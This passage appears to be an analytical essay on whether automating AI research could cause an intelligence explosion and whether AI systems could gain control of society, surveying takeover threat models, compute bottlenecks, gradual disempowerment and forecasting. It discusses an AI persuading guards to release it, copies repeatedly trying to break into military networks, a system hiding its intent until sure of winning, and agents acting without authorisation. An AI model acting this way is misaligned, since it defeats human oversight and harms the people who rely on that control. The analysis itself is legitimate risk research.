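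*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector speeds up the others, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

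The result is a good reason not to dismiss an explosion just because returns to software research are slightly below 1. The six-year date is more doubtful, because six years is a short time to design a new generation of chips, build the factories and connect them to a power supply. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than the software loop. They cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

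A smaller economic loop is already running inside AI companies. Better models bring in revenue or investment, which pays for chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. Models that hold *C* fixed therefore don't describe the present, though they do show whether software could keep accelerating if the supply of new chips stopped.

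### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

Artificial researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. A company with a million artificial researchers and the same chips might make much more progress, or the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

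Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, there is no substitution, as with left and right shoes. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally at the start. Unlimited labour can then raise research output at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, and at most 16-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

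In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computing as relative prices changed. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so the loop could plausibly continue without more chips. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, σ was close to 0, which means that extra thinking may achieve little without a proportionate increase in computing.

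The same purchases of computing power can support both conclusions. A company that buys ten times as much computing power for each researcher may be replacing thought with trial and error, or it may be running the same number of experiments, each ten times as large. The two researchers warn that their data on computing and wages are limited. They also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

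Eth and Davidson's main reply, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so they might keep speeding both up.

This is a good reply if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose σ is 0, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, neither limits the other. The exponent is still 1.2, and the loop still explodes after ten years. But if every useful experiment must use a fixed share of the company's chips, however efficient the algorithms become, the number of experiments never rises. The exponent then falls to 0.4, and efficiency grows only about tenfold in ten years. The dispute therefore depends less on σ than on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

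Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much small experiments reveal about much larger models. They may reveal little, but researchers can already make some useful extrapolations from very small models, which more research might improve. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most important innovations helped large models most is a reason for pessimism. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Companies were rapidly buying more chips, so they may have looked for ideas that work well at large scale and neglected those that work at small scale. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find plenty of ideas that humans had no reason to look for.

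Past data may never settle the matter, because companies have never had abundant researchers and few chips. The best test would be to randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing and see which make more progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they could go with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

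Even with enough chips, other things could slow the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much these waits would matter. Good training data may also be scarce. A model can learn programming by testing whether its code works, but in biology a test may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data would hold back the growth of broad abilities more than the growth of efficiency.

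### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues use their model to ask whether AI already improves itself fast enough for the process to accelerate without more staff or chips. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency takes three times as much research effort and adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The process therefore sustains itself if seven more points make AI research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the process to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

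The actual figure seems to be lower. In early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, AI had gained about 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. That is a compound productivity increase of about 9% per point, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

This conclusion depends on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that the return to research is exactly 1. If it is instead 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the loop is already just strong enough to meet it.

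However, the fourfold gain is only what staff reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A 1.4-fold gain over 16 points is only about 2% per point, so the loop would have to be about seven times as strong to reach the 15% threshold, which is within Naam's range of five to ten times. Whether the loop appears nearly self-sustaining or far from it therefore depends mostly on whether the estimate uses the survey of Anthropic's staff or the survey of other technical workers.

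Both surveys ask people about their own productivity, but AI progress may speed up by much less. Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff thought AI had made them four times as productive, and METR judged that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. These figures cover different periods and aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that a large increase in work produces a much smaller increase in progress.

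A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI assistants made research twice as fast and later assistants added nothing more, progress would stay at twice the old pace. To detect an explosion, we would need to see each improvement in AI speed up research further without extra chips or staff, but Anthropic has had more of both.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rose to 26% in August 2026, has a similar limitation. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has taken over the tasks that matter most for the next model. A high score shows that AI does a lot of the work, but the work could be no better than before.

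The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the labour valuable, but it is mainly evidence of a larger quantity of labour, as Ord's model would predict.

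There is some evidence, though less, that AI is getting better at the thinking behind research. Anthropic compared the decisions of its human researchers with those of its models. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which AI sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. More copies of a worse researcher might not choose better experiments, and choosing better ones would be particularly valuable to a company that is short of chips.

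These successes don't yet amount to general research ability. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

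## Is there a level of ability at which AI systems would gain control?

An intelligence explosion would be much less worrying if people could still decide what to do with the results. Many writers expect that above some level of ability, AI systems would decide instead. The control they have in mind is the power to settle a society's most important questions, such as who gets the land, the electricity and the weapons, in a way that people can't overrule. In 2026, several AI agents acted without authorisation, and some broke into outside companies' computers, but breaking into computers doesn't amount to control over a society.

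People who talk about such a threshold may be making any of four claims:

- *A fixed level of ability.* Any system that reaches a certain level can gain control, wherever it is and whoever opposes it.
- *A relative advantage.* A system can gain control if it is far enough ahead of people and of rival AI systems, so the level it needs rises and falls with theirs.
- *A point of no return.* After some moment, people can no longer prevent AI systems from gaining control, even if the systems don't have it yet and nobody has noticed.
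- *A gradual shift.* Power passes from people to AI systems little by little, and there is no threshold.

These claims need different evidence. A good enough test could show that a system had reached a fixed level of ability, but it could show a relative advantage only if somebody also tested the system's opponents. It might reveal nothing about a point of no return that depended on politics. No test of ability would show whether a system would try to gain control.

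### Two equally able systems

AI systems would gain control at a fixed level of ability only if their power depended on ability alone. Suppose two organisations run the same program, so their systems are equally able. A company runs a million copies, which handle its payments and write software for several national power grids, and the staff who are supposed to check their work mostly no longer do. A laboratory runs one copy on a computer with no network connection, and three people read all its output before anyone acts on it.

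The company's copies might be able to seize a lot of power. The laboratory's copy can print text. If the program were above a fixed threshold of ability for gaining control, the laboratory's copy would gain control too.

A defender can accept this and say that a sufficiently able system would talk its three readers into releasing it. In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show this was possible by playing a confined AI in two text-only conversations. Both opponents had been confident they could keep an AI confined, and both let him out. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check how he did it. Yudkowsky isn't a superintelligence, so if his experiment is evidence about thresholds, it suggests that human-level ability is enough against one careless guard. We can learn little from it about the level needed against three careful guards.

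The level of ability an AI system would need to gain control therefore depends on how many copies are running, what they have access to, and how strong their opponents are. We can't state the threshold without knowing these conditions, just as we can't state the boiling point of water without knowing the pressure. Water boils at 100°C at sea level but at about 70°C at the top of Everest.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses part of this idea as a "capability-control gap":

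G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the relevant capabilities of AI systems, C_control for people's means of governing them, and t for time. Suppose C_AI rises from 100 to 150 while C_control rises from 120 to 190. The systems have become much more capable, but people's lead over them has grown from 20 to 40. The formula is only schematic, because nobody has a common unit for the two quantities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no universal safety threshold and states that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. It adds that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

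There may well be a level of ability against which no realistic defence would hold, but knowing this is of limited use. Most AI systems will face defences much weaker than the best anyone could build, so people could lose control long before any system reached that level.

### Taking over the world as a separate capacity

Chalmers calls it "a substantive question" whether other capacities would grow along with a self-amplifying one, and he includes the ability to take over the world among those capacities.

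A fixed threshold is a special case of the loose tracking that Chalmers defined for his capacities G and H. If H is the capacity to take over the world and G loosely tracks it, then some level of G guarantees enough H to succeed, and that level would be the threshold. Anyone who claims that such a threshold exists therefore needs the correlation between G and H that Chalmers left open.

Even with the correlation, AI systems wouldn't automatically gain control. Chalmers assumes that someone who has a capacity will use it if sufficiently motivated and "in reasonably favorable circumstances". The laboratory's copy and the company's copies could have the same capacity to take over the world while only the company's copies are in favourable circumstances. The capacity could therefore explode without people losing control, if they kept the circumstances unfavourable.

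Processing capacity could supply some of what a takeover requires. Conquerors don't need to be more intelligent than the people they conquer. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and conquered an empire, helped by steel weapons, local allies, and diseases to which the Spanish had more resistance. Numbers matter too, particularly after the conquest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Machines no more intelligent than an average police officer could remove that restraint if there were enough of them.

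Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward explosion, in which they turn more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. He considers the outward explosion the threat to people outside it, because they would soon be competing with the machines for resources. The computers wouldn't have to get any better for this to happen. However, he assumes the machines are already more intelligent than the outsiders, who would probably have no option but to flee.

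More copies help only if each copy has some chance of success. Suppose one copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a military network. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets in is 63% with 10,000 copies and 99% with 50,000. But copies of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts won't be independent.

Failed attempts can also warn the defenders. Suppose the copies try one after another, and each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who can shut them all down. The chance that any copy gets in before that happens is then only about 1%, however many copies there are. A more intelligent system might get in on the first attempt. Greater intelligence is therefore most valuable when a system gets few attempts, and processing capacity is most valuable when it can keep trying without being stopped.

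### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom gives the best-known account of a relative advantage. He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve complete world domination. These advantages can include weapons, money and allies as well as intelligence, and the level required depends on what everyone else has.

Bostrom thought that one project could gain a large enough advantage to take control if machine intelligence rose from the human level to far above it within days or weeks, since its rivals would probably still be below the human level when its rise ended. If the rise took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

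The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the ability of both doubles every year. The leader is then 1.4 times as able as its rival. If both double every week, the same six-month lead makes the leader 67 million times as able. The same is true if speed or the number of copies doubles instead, so an explosion in processing capacity could also turn a small lead into an enormous one. But a system with 67 million times as many operations per second wouldn't necessarily have 67 million times the power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take control of the world, though this was partly because it didn't try.

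In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people to gorillas to show what a large advantage might mean. The gorillas' fate now depends more on us than on them, and our fate might come to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Bostrom adds that we have one advantage over the gorillas, because we make the first move.

The comparison with gorillas is a good reason to avoid being far behind, but it gives little support for a fixed threshold. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), attributes human power to abilities such as planning and cooperation, combined with inherited culture and technology. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but were far less of a danger to gorillas. Bostrom's defenders can reply that AI wouldn't need 50,000 years, because its training already includes much of what people have written down. Training does provide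 that knowledge, but an AI system would still have to acquire mines, ports and armies or persuade people to use them on its behalf.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence would gain control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody can predict how it would win, just as an ordinary chess player can't predict an engine's moves but can predict that the engine will win. They don't claim to know how intelligent it would have to be. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung earns them more money than the last until one kills everybody.

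In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. Even the best engine can't win with a lone king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a real system can get more pieces by earning money, persuading people and breaking into computers. The AI in the book's central story does much of this before it becomes superintelligent.

This is a good answer, and it makes ability matter more in the world than on a chessboard, where the pieces are fixed. But the outcome then also depends on how long the system takes to gather its pieces and whether anyone stops it. The book's story makes a takeover imaginable but gives no reason to put the threshold at one level of intelligence rather than another.

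Hanson doubted that a small project could ever get so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that planned to build tools for improving its own tools, keep the best ones to itself, and suddenly take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s. His team built tools to make itself better at building tools, but it did not take over most industries.

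Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the most important part of the process, because his team still thought with human brains. An AI could improve the part that does the thinking. This explains why the loop might be stronger for AI than for Engelbart, but not why one project would keep all the gains. If its rivals could buy, copy or rediscover most of its improvements, the whole industry would advance together, and no single system would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the others.

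The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single system to worry about. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described superhuman ability spread over many AI services, each with a limited task. One might design drugs while another looked for errors in the designs. Together, the services could outperform humanity without any of them having plans for the world, and people could use some of them to check others.

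The usual reply is that customers will want AI agents that can carry out long projects without supervision, and companies already sell them. This is a strong objection to any forecast that people will use only limited services. The defence could still work, though, because people could use limited services to monitor the agents. Whether that would work again depends on the ability of those services relative to the agents.

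### The point of no return

People might lose the chance to prevent a takeover well before one happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued this in the essay "The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over". He wrote that anyone deciding how to spend the next few years should care about the day when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer significantly reduce it.

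In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and other developers are about to build and release their own. It might take years for any system to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled. In another, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

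The persuasion example suggests that the point of no return could come while AI is still mediocre at nearly everything, in which case measuring general ability wouldn't reveal it. Even a small improvement in persuasion might be enough if the systems could hold millions of conversations a day.

One commenter objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it only makes sense relative to some means of intervening. If someone drops a ball from a great height, when it becomes too late to stop it from hitting the ground depends on the net available. Ignoring air resistance, a net that can stop the ball at up to 49 metres per second has to catch it within five seconds. A net that can stop it at twice that speed allows ten seconds, even though the ball falls in the same way.

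Kokotajlo agreed, but pointed out that he had defined the point relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence. The commenter still doubted that something as complicated as influence would run out on any identifiable day, and suggested that people may have lost some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Another commenter suggested 1837, saying that Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about his computer.

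Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring from the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count. By that measure, the point of no return comes when people have lost most of their current influence.

This makes the definition workable, but the date it gives depends on when someone applies it. Suppose people have 100 units of influence today, and the point of no return comes when they have lost 90% of it, leaving 10 units. Someone who starts planning when only 10 units are left will put the point later, at 1 unit, and will have applied the definition just as correctly. Influence can also increase, as another commenter suggested, because people will know more in future about what they are dealing with, and they may get better means of intervening while events are already under way.

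### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control without anyone ever seizing it. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose influence because AI is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a city wants less crime, but it measures reported crime. A system told to reduce reported crime may do best by discouraging people from reporting it.

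Christiano expected that people would, for a while, notice when a measure was failing and choose a better one. But he thought the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to correct in this way, and that society would be run according to measures that had little to do with what anyone wanted. He also thought this process might end suddenly if a war or some other shock made many automated systems fail at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

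Kulveit and colleagues develop the gradual account furthest. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people's work. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like a government funded by oil revenue.

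None of this requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI system that seeks power. The machines need only be more competitive than people, which they would be if they did the same job equally well at half the price. Once AI can do a wide range of jobs, growth in processing capacity and efficiency could therefore drive the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Christiano's concern that AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. Speed and scale come from processing capacity, and enough of either would overwhelm a human inspector even if each decision were easy to understand.

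People also might not feel worse off. If their incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, and AI systems directed the rest of the spending, people would direct only 2% of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

A gradual shift can include a point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and one process they describe helps explain why. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. A country that has trained no new air traffic controllers for thirty years can't go back to human ones within a month. There would be no threshold of any kind only if people could reverse the shift at every stage, and the gradual account gives reasons to doubt that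 they could.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that people in Kulveit and colleagues' account do surprisingly little in response to what is happening to them. He thinks the account treats technology as the main cause of social change and considers only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, people who lose their jobs and influence would probably organise, and the resulting conflict could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology makes change possible but people decide whether to pursue it.

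Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. Attempts to protect people in one part of society can make them more vulnerable in another. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a government that no longer relies on them. AI surveillance might also stop protests before they have any effect.

This reply is convincing for the later stages, when the government already has machines to do its policing, but much less so for the early ones, when most voters, soldiers and police officers are still people with something to lose. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he doesn't claim it would. He thinks fear of advanced AI might cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

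### Is intelligence the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate relies too heavily on the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace it with *capability* and *power*, which roughly mean what a system can do and how far it can change the world around it. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced, and they think more and more jobs will consist of controlling it.

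The company and the laboratory with the same program illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, because the copies are equally capable but have very unequal power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can stay in control by limiting what AI systems can access, without having to limit how intelligent the systems are.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will repeatedly improve itself and become so capable that any argument about what it can't do will be irrelevant. But they deny that capability automatically brings power, so forecasting much greater capability doesn't answer them without an explanation of how the system gets out of the laboratory.

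*ai is not normal technology* replies more modestly that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies, let alone normal. That is right, since even slow change might eventually leave people dealing with something entirely new. But this argument doesn't show that people would lose power to AI.

A better reply is that people may hand power to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and governments to face similar pressure from rival governments. Capability would then bring power because people most want to put capable systems in charge.

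Beliefs about intelligence could add to the pressure. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), much of the race to build superhuman AI rests on the idea that "intelligence = power", with each company or country expecting to hold the power itself. Jedlička discusses how such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a government that believes the most intelligent AI will win the next war has a reason to give AI command of its weapons, which would make the AI powerful partly because people had assumed it would be.

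Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people are free to choose differently, and that a company that gives an unreliable system control of its bank account will soon regret it. That should deter companies from handing power to systems that fail often. It deters them less when the systems work well, which is when their owners will be most tempted to stop checking.

### Can people cross a blurred boundary?

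One might object that there can't be a boundary if nobody can say where it is. Running one more copy of a program, or giving it one more password, never turns a world that people control into one they don't, so it seems that no number of such steps can.

The same reasoning would prove that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but it must be wrong, because some men are bald. A boundary can be blurred and still have clear cases on either side. People are clearly in control if they can switch off every AI system immediately and get by without them, and clearly not in control if machines run the police, the power stations and the courts, and ignore every instruction to stop.

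Chalmers relies on the same point. If there is no sharp line between AI+ and lesser systems, he says, we can start the series with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. A blurred line is a problem for someone who predicts the exact date of a takeover, but much less of one for someone who predicts only the decade, unless the blur spans decades, as it easily could in the gradual account.

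People can also disagree about control for reasons other than vagueness. Two people who can't decide whether a man is bald can at least agree on how much hair he has, but people judging control often disagree about what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. But they warn that we often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a whole society serves its people. A company whose directors approve whatever an AI recommends could count as fully under human control or not at all, depending on whether we look at who approves the decisions or who proposes them.

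*Self-sufficient AI* is a more definite milestone than "control". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes it as a set of AI systems with enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to keep growing without any human labour. If a plague killed everyone, the systems could repair themselves and go on making chips. She finds this milestone relatively concrete and easy to imagine.

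Self-sufficiency isn't the same as control, though. Human rulers have always depended on farmers, so AI systems might rule people while still needing them. A self-sufficient network of factories might also do exactly what its owners told it to. Self-sufficiency depends on the number of robots and factories as well as on ability, so AI systems might take years to reach it after becoming intelligent enough to run everything.

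Hutter doubts that we could easily tell whether we have passed the point after which a singularity is unavoidable. He thinks we may already have passed it, because resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult, though not impossible. People usually place that point at the first superintelligent machines. It is just as difficult to tell whether we have passed the point after which AI will gain control.

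Whether we have passed the point of no return depends partly on how much free will we attribute to people and societies. Hutter compares our position to that of a spaceship close to a black hole's event horizon, which might escape in principle but is doomed in practice because its engines are too weak. If "can prevent" means that some possible series of human actions would work, we will hardly ever reach the point of no return, because, as one of Kokotajlo's commenters observed, somebody could always type out the code for a friendly superintelligence. If it means that governments and companies are at all likely to take an action that would work, we may have passed the point years ago. Even a perfect test of every AI system's intelligence wouldn't settle which meaning to use.

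## Can the date of such a threshold be forecast?

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control "at some stage", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Because he named no year, nobody has been able to prove him wrong. Later writers did give dates, but mostly for when very intelligent machines would arrive rather than when they would take control.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Main basis | Outcome by October 2026 |
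|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity | By 2000 | His own judgement | Didn't happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware trends | Window still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity | By 2021 | Hardware trends | Didn't happen, and he had already dropped the date |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Estimates of when people could emulate a brain | Deadline not reached |
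| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | About 2045 | Growth in computing power | Deadline not reached |

Chalmers listed most of these dates in 2010, but some of the original predictions are more cautious than his list suggests. Good wrote only that it was "more probable than not" that his machine would be built in the twentieth century. If a forecaster is right to be 60% confident in each of their predictions, about four in ten will still be wrong, so one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgement.

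Good made several other forecasts, though. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and that the machine would cost about half a billion dollars. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. His central guesses were all 16 to 24 years away. They didn't come from a hardware trend either, since Good warned that his famous paper would be speculative and would leave out transistors.

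Some of the most notorious early forecasts are unreliable quotations. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. However, Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

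Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast is still open, but it isn't clear what would fulfil it. In the same essay, he remarked that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By a loose standard that counts such a pairing, greater-than-human intelligence had arrived before 2005. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by the dates but described creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. If that is the requirement, weakness in a single creative skill could delay the event for years.

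Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 has a similar problem. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he describes the singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, connects his forecast to when the world's computers have more computing power than all human brains combined, with superhuman AI appearing at about the same time. Computers could pass that total without any fusion and without any machine being more intelligent than a person.

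### What a hardware trend can date

Yudkowsky and Vinge both relied on the steady improvement of computers. To predict a date for superhuman AI from this trend, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, that someone knows how much computing power a brain has, and that the right software will be ready soon after the hardware.

The second assumption alone can move the date by decades. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in 2012 and the larger one in 2058.

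Vinge thought that writing the software would take many false starts, so the machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A hardware trend therefore gives an earliest plausible date, and the length of the wait after that is a guess.

He also said that if no singularity was coming, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In 2010 he reported that hardware was still on track. He had set a fair test in advance and his forecast passed it, but hardware progress still couldn't be used to predict when the software would arrive.

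The choice of trend matters too. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a sensible measure of industrial progress in his day. Computing power seems a better guide to machine intelligence than coal, but the forecaster still has to show that growth in computing power will bring about the predicted threshold.

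### What a forecast needs

A forecast is much easier to judge when it concerns a definite event, as two predictions about chess show. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which in practice meant the best human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that this happened in 1997. Simon was therefore clearly wrong and Kurzweil clearly right.

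To be coherent in this sense, a forecast needs four things:

- *A defined event.* People who disagree about the future should be able to agree on what would count as the event.
- *An observable sign.* Something has to look different depending on whether the event has happened.
- *A judge.* Somebody has to be able to inspect the evidence and give a verdict that both sides accept.
- *Stated conditions.* The forecaster should say in advance what would make the forecast void rather than wrong.

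Simon's chess forecast had all four, and he even made an exception in case the rules barred computers from the championship. The forecast was coherent, although it turned out to be wrong.

Forecasters can easily abuse conditions to excuse a failed forecast, so Chalmers defined his defeaters narrowly. Vinge avoided this problem by stating hardly any conditions. He claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, because any government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. His forecast has the virtue of being easier to refute, but making it requires great confidence about politics.

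Forecasts of when an ultraintelligent machine will arrive become harder to judge as the event gets closer, because the term is vague. It was clear in 2000 that no such machine existed, even without a precise definition. The definition matters much more when machines are better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others.

### Trying the test on "AI gains control"

Suppose two people bet in 2026 on whether AI will gain control by 2040. By 2040, AI systems draft every law and the legislature passes nearly all of them. Both people could claim to have won unless they had agreed in 2026 whether control meant making the decisions or being impossible to overrule.

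They could settle on the second meaning, but would then have trouble finding a sign of it. Legislators who never try to overrule the machines don't find out whether they can. A capable system that planned to resist might also behave perfectly until it was sure of winning.

The point of no return is harder still to forecast, because it may leave no sign. If AI systems openly took over in 2040, historians could conclude that people lost their last chance sometime before then, but choosing between 2031 and 2038 would require knowing what governments could have achieved if they had tried harder. If no takeover has happened by 2040, people may still have already lost their chance. Nobody could therefore tell in any year, by looking at the world, whether the forecast was right.

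Even the start of the process might be hard to see. Vinge thought the event that set off a singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he also considered a slow transition lasting years, in which people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended.

The bet also needs a judge. If AI systems control society, they may also control the courts, the news and the historical records, and they may prefer people to believe that nothing has changed. Someone who bet on a takeover could probably never collect, so the odds wouldn't be a reliable guide to what people believe.

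The conditions are a problem because people react to forecasts. If a government believes that AI will gain control in 2035, it may stop the research, which would make the forecast wrong. Fisher and Severini worry about the opposite reaction. If companies and governments think that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and it may arrive partly for that reason. A forecaster can deal with this by predicting what will happen if, for example, no large country restricts AI research before 2030, but that doesn't answer someone who wants to know what will actually happen.

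Forecasts of narrower events would pass the test. Someone could predict that by 2035 a group of AI systems will have kept running for a year despite a national government's public attempts to shut them down. Everyone would know roughly what to look for, and journalists could check. Such an event would fall far short of control over a society, but it would at least involve power, unlike most of the milestones that forecasters now use.

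### The milestones that forecasters use instead

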